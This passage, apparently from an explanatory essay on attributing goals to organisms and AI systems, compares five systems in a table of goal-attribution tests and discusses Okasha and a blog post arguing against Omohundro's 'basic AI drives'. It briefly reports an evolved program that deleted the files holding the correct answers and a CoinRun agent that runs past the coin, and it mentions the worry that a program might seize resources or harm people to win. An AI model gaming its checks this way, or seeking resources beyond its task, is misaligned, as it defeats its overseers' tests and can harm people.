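The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha has examined when biologists are justified in talking as if an organism had a goal. His main condition is unity of purpose, which requires an organism's evolved traits to contribute to a single overall end. Genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the genome violate this condition.

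A genome whose eight moves all lead to the cheese has this kind of unity. One of Ackley and Littman's creatures lacks it if its evaluation network undervalues the plants it approaches by instinct. The population of approaching and avoiding mice also lacks unity, even though each mouse has it.

Okasha is more sceptical about treating natural selection itself as an agent that chooses between organisms. The population that cycles through rock, paper and scissors illustrates the difficulty, because selection does not consistently bring it closer to any state.

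### Goals that belong only to designers

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a 2018 blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argues against all of these attributions of goals. According to the post, the goals belong to people because people choose the algorithm and the search space, whether the algorithm uses symbolic rules, neural networks or evolution. The post describes "the AI has goal x" as a potentially useful way for designers to talk, but expresses doubt that it is true.

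The post then argues, against Omohundro, that a chess program could never start acquiring resources or harming people to win. Its goal has meaning only within the search space of chess, so by definition it cannot lead the program outside that space.

This is right for a program that can only output chess moves. But people sometimes create a larger search space than they realise. The evolved program that deleted the files containing the correct answers was doing something its code allowed, although its designers had presumably not thought of deletion as part of the problem. We also can't predict from the designers' goals that the CoinRun agent will run past the coin. If we reserve the word "goal" for people, we need another word for what such an agent steers towards.

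### Comparing five systems

The table applies the tests to five systems. The planner looks for a route to the cheese and replans if it receives new information. The expert system diagnoses infections with fixed rules. The maze network is the trained network that Mini and colleagues studied. The evolved controller is a list of eight moves that follows shortest paths to the top right corner. The population is the mixture of mice that approach the cheese and mice that avoid it. Some entries extend a test beyond the cases its author discussed.

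| Test | Planner | Expert system | Maze network | Evolved controller | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a goal predict it better than chance? | Yes, 0.69 for cheese | Yes for correct diagnoses; no for recovery if nobody acts on them | Slightly, about 0.09 for cheese over the corner | Yes for the corner; less for cheese that moves | Slightly, 0.19 for cheese |
| Does a goal predict it better than a mechanism? | Yes, over enough different routes | Depends on how many rules it has | Probably, if the goals include both cheese and corner | Yes, about 51 to 1 | Unclear, since members differ |
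| Does it adapt if its actions have new effects? | Yes, if somebody describes them | Only together with its authors | Only together with its training | Only together with breeding | Yes, while breeding continues |
| Does it suit many reward functions? | Probably, since it avoids standing still | No clear answer | Probably, for the same reason as the planner | Probably, for the same reason as the planner | Applies only to members |
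| Does a represented goal control it? | Yes | Usually not | Partly; it represents the cheese's position | No | No |
| Did it acquire a function by learning or selection? | No | No | Yes | By selection, but not by its own learning | No; selection acts on its members |
| Does it have unity of purpose? | Yes | Depends on the rules | Only partly | Yes | No |
| Does it have a goal if only designers can? | No | No | No | No | No |

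The maze network's score of 0.09 comes from treating each maze as a single choice between the cheese and the corner. The mouse chose the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. The measure gives the same score to a preference and its opposite, so the score for preferring the corner is also 0.09. A utility function that included distance would probably score higher, since distance helped to predict which way the mouse went.

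The verdicts do not follow the division into symbolic, neural and evolutionary systems. The planner and the expert system are both symbolic but get different verdicts in several rows. The planner has the most explicit goal of the five, but it fails the historical test because its goal came from a programmer. The evolved controller does well on tests based only on behaviour, but fails those that involve swapping its controls or looking inside it for a goal.
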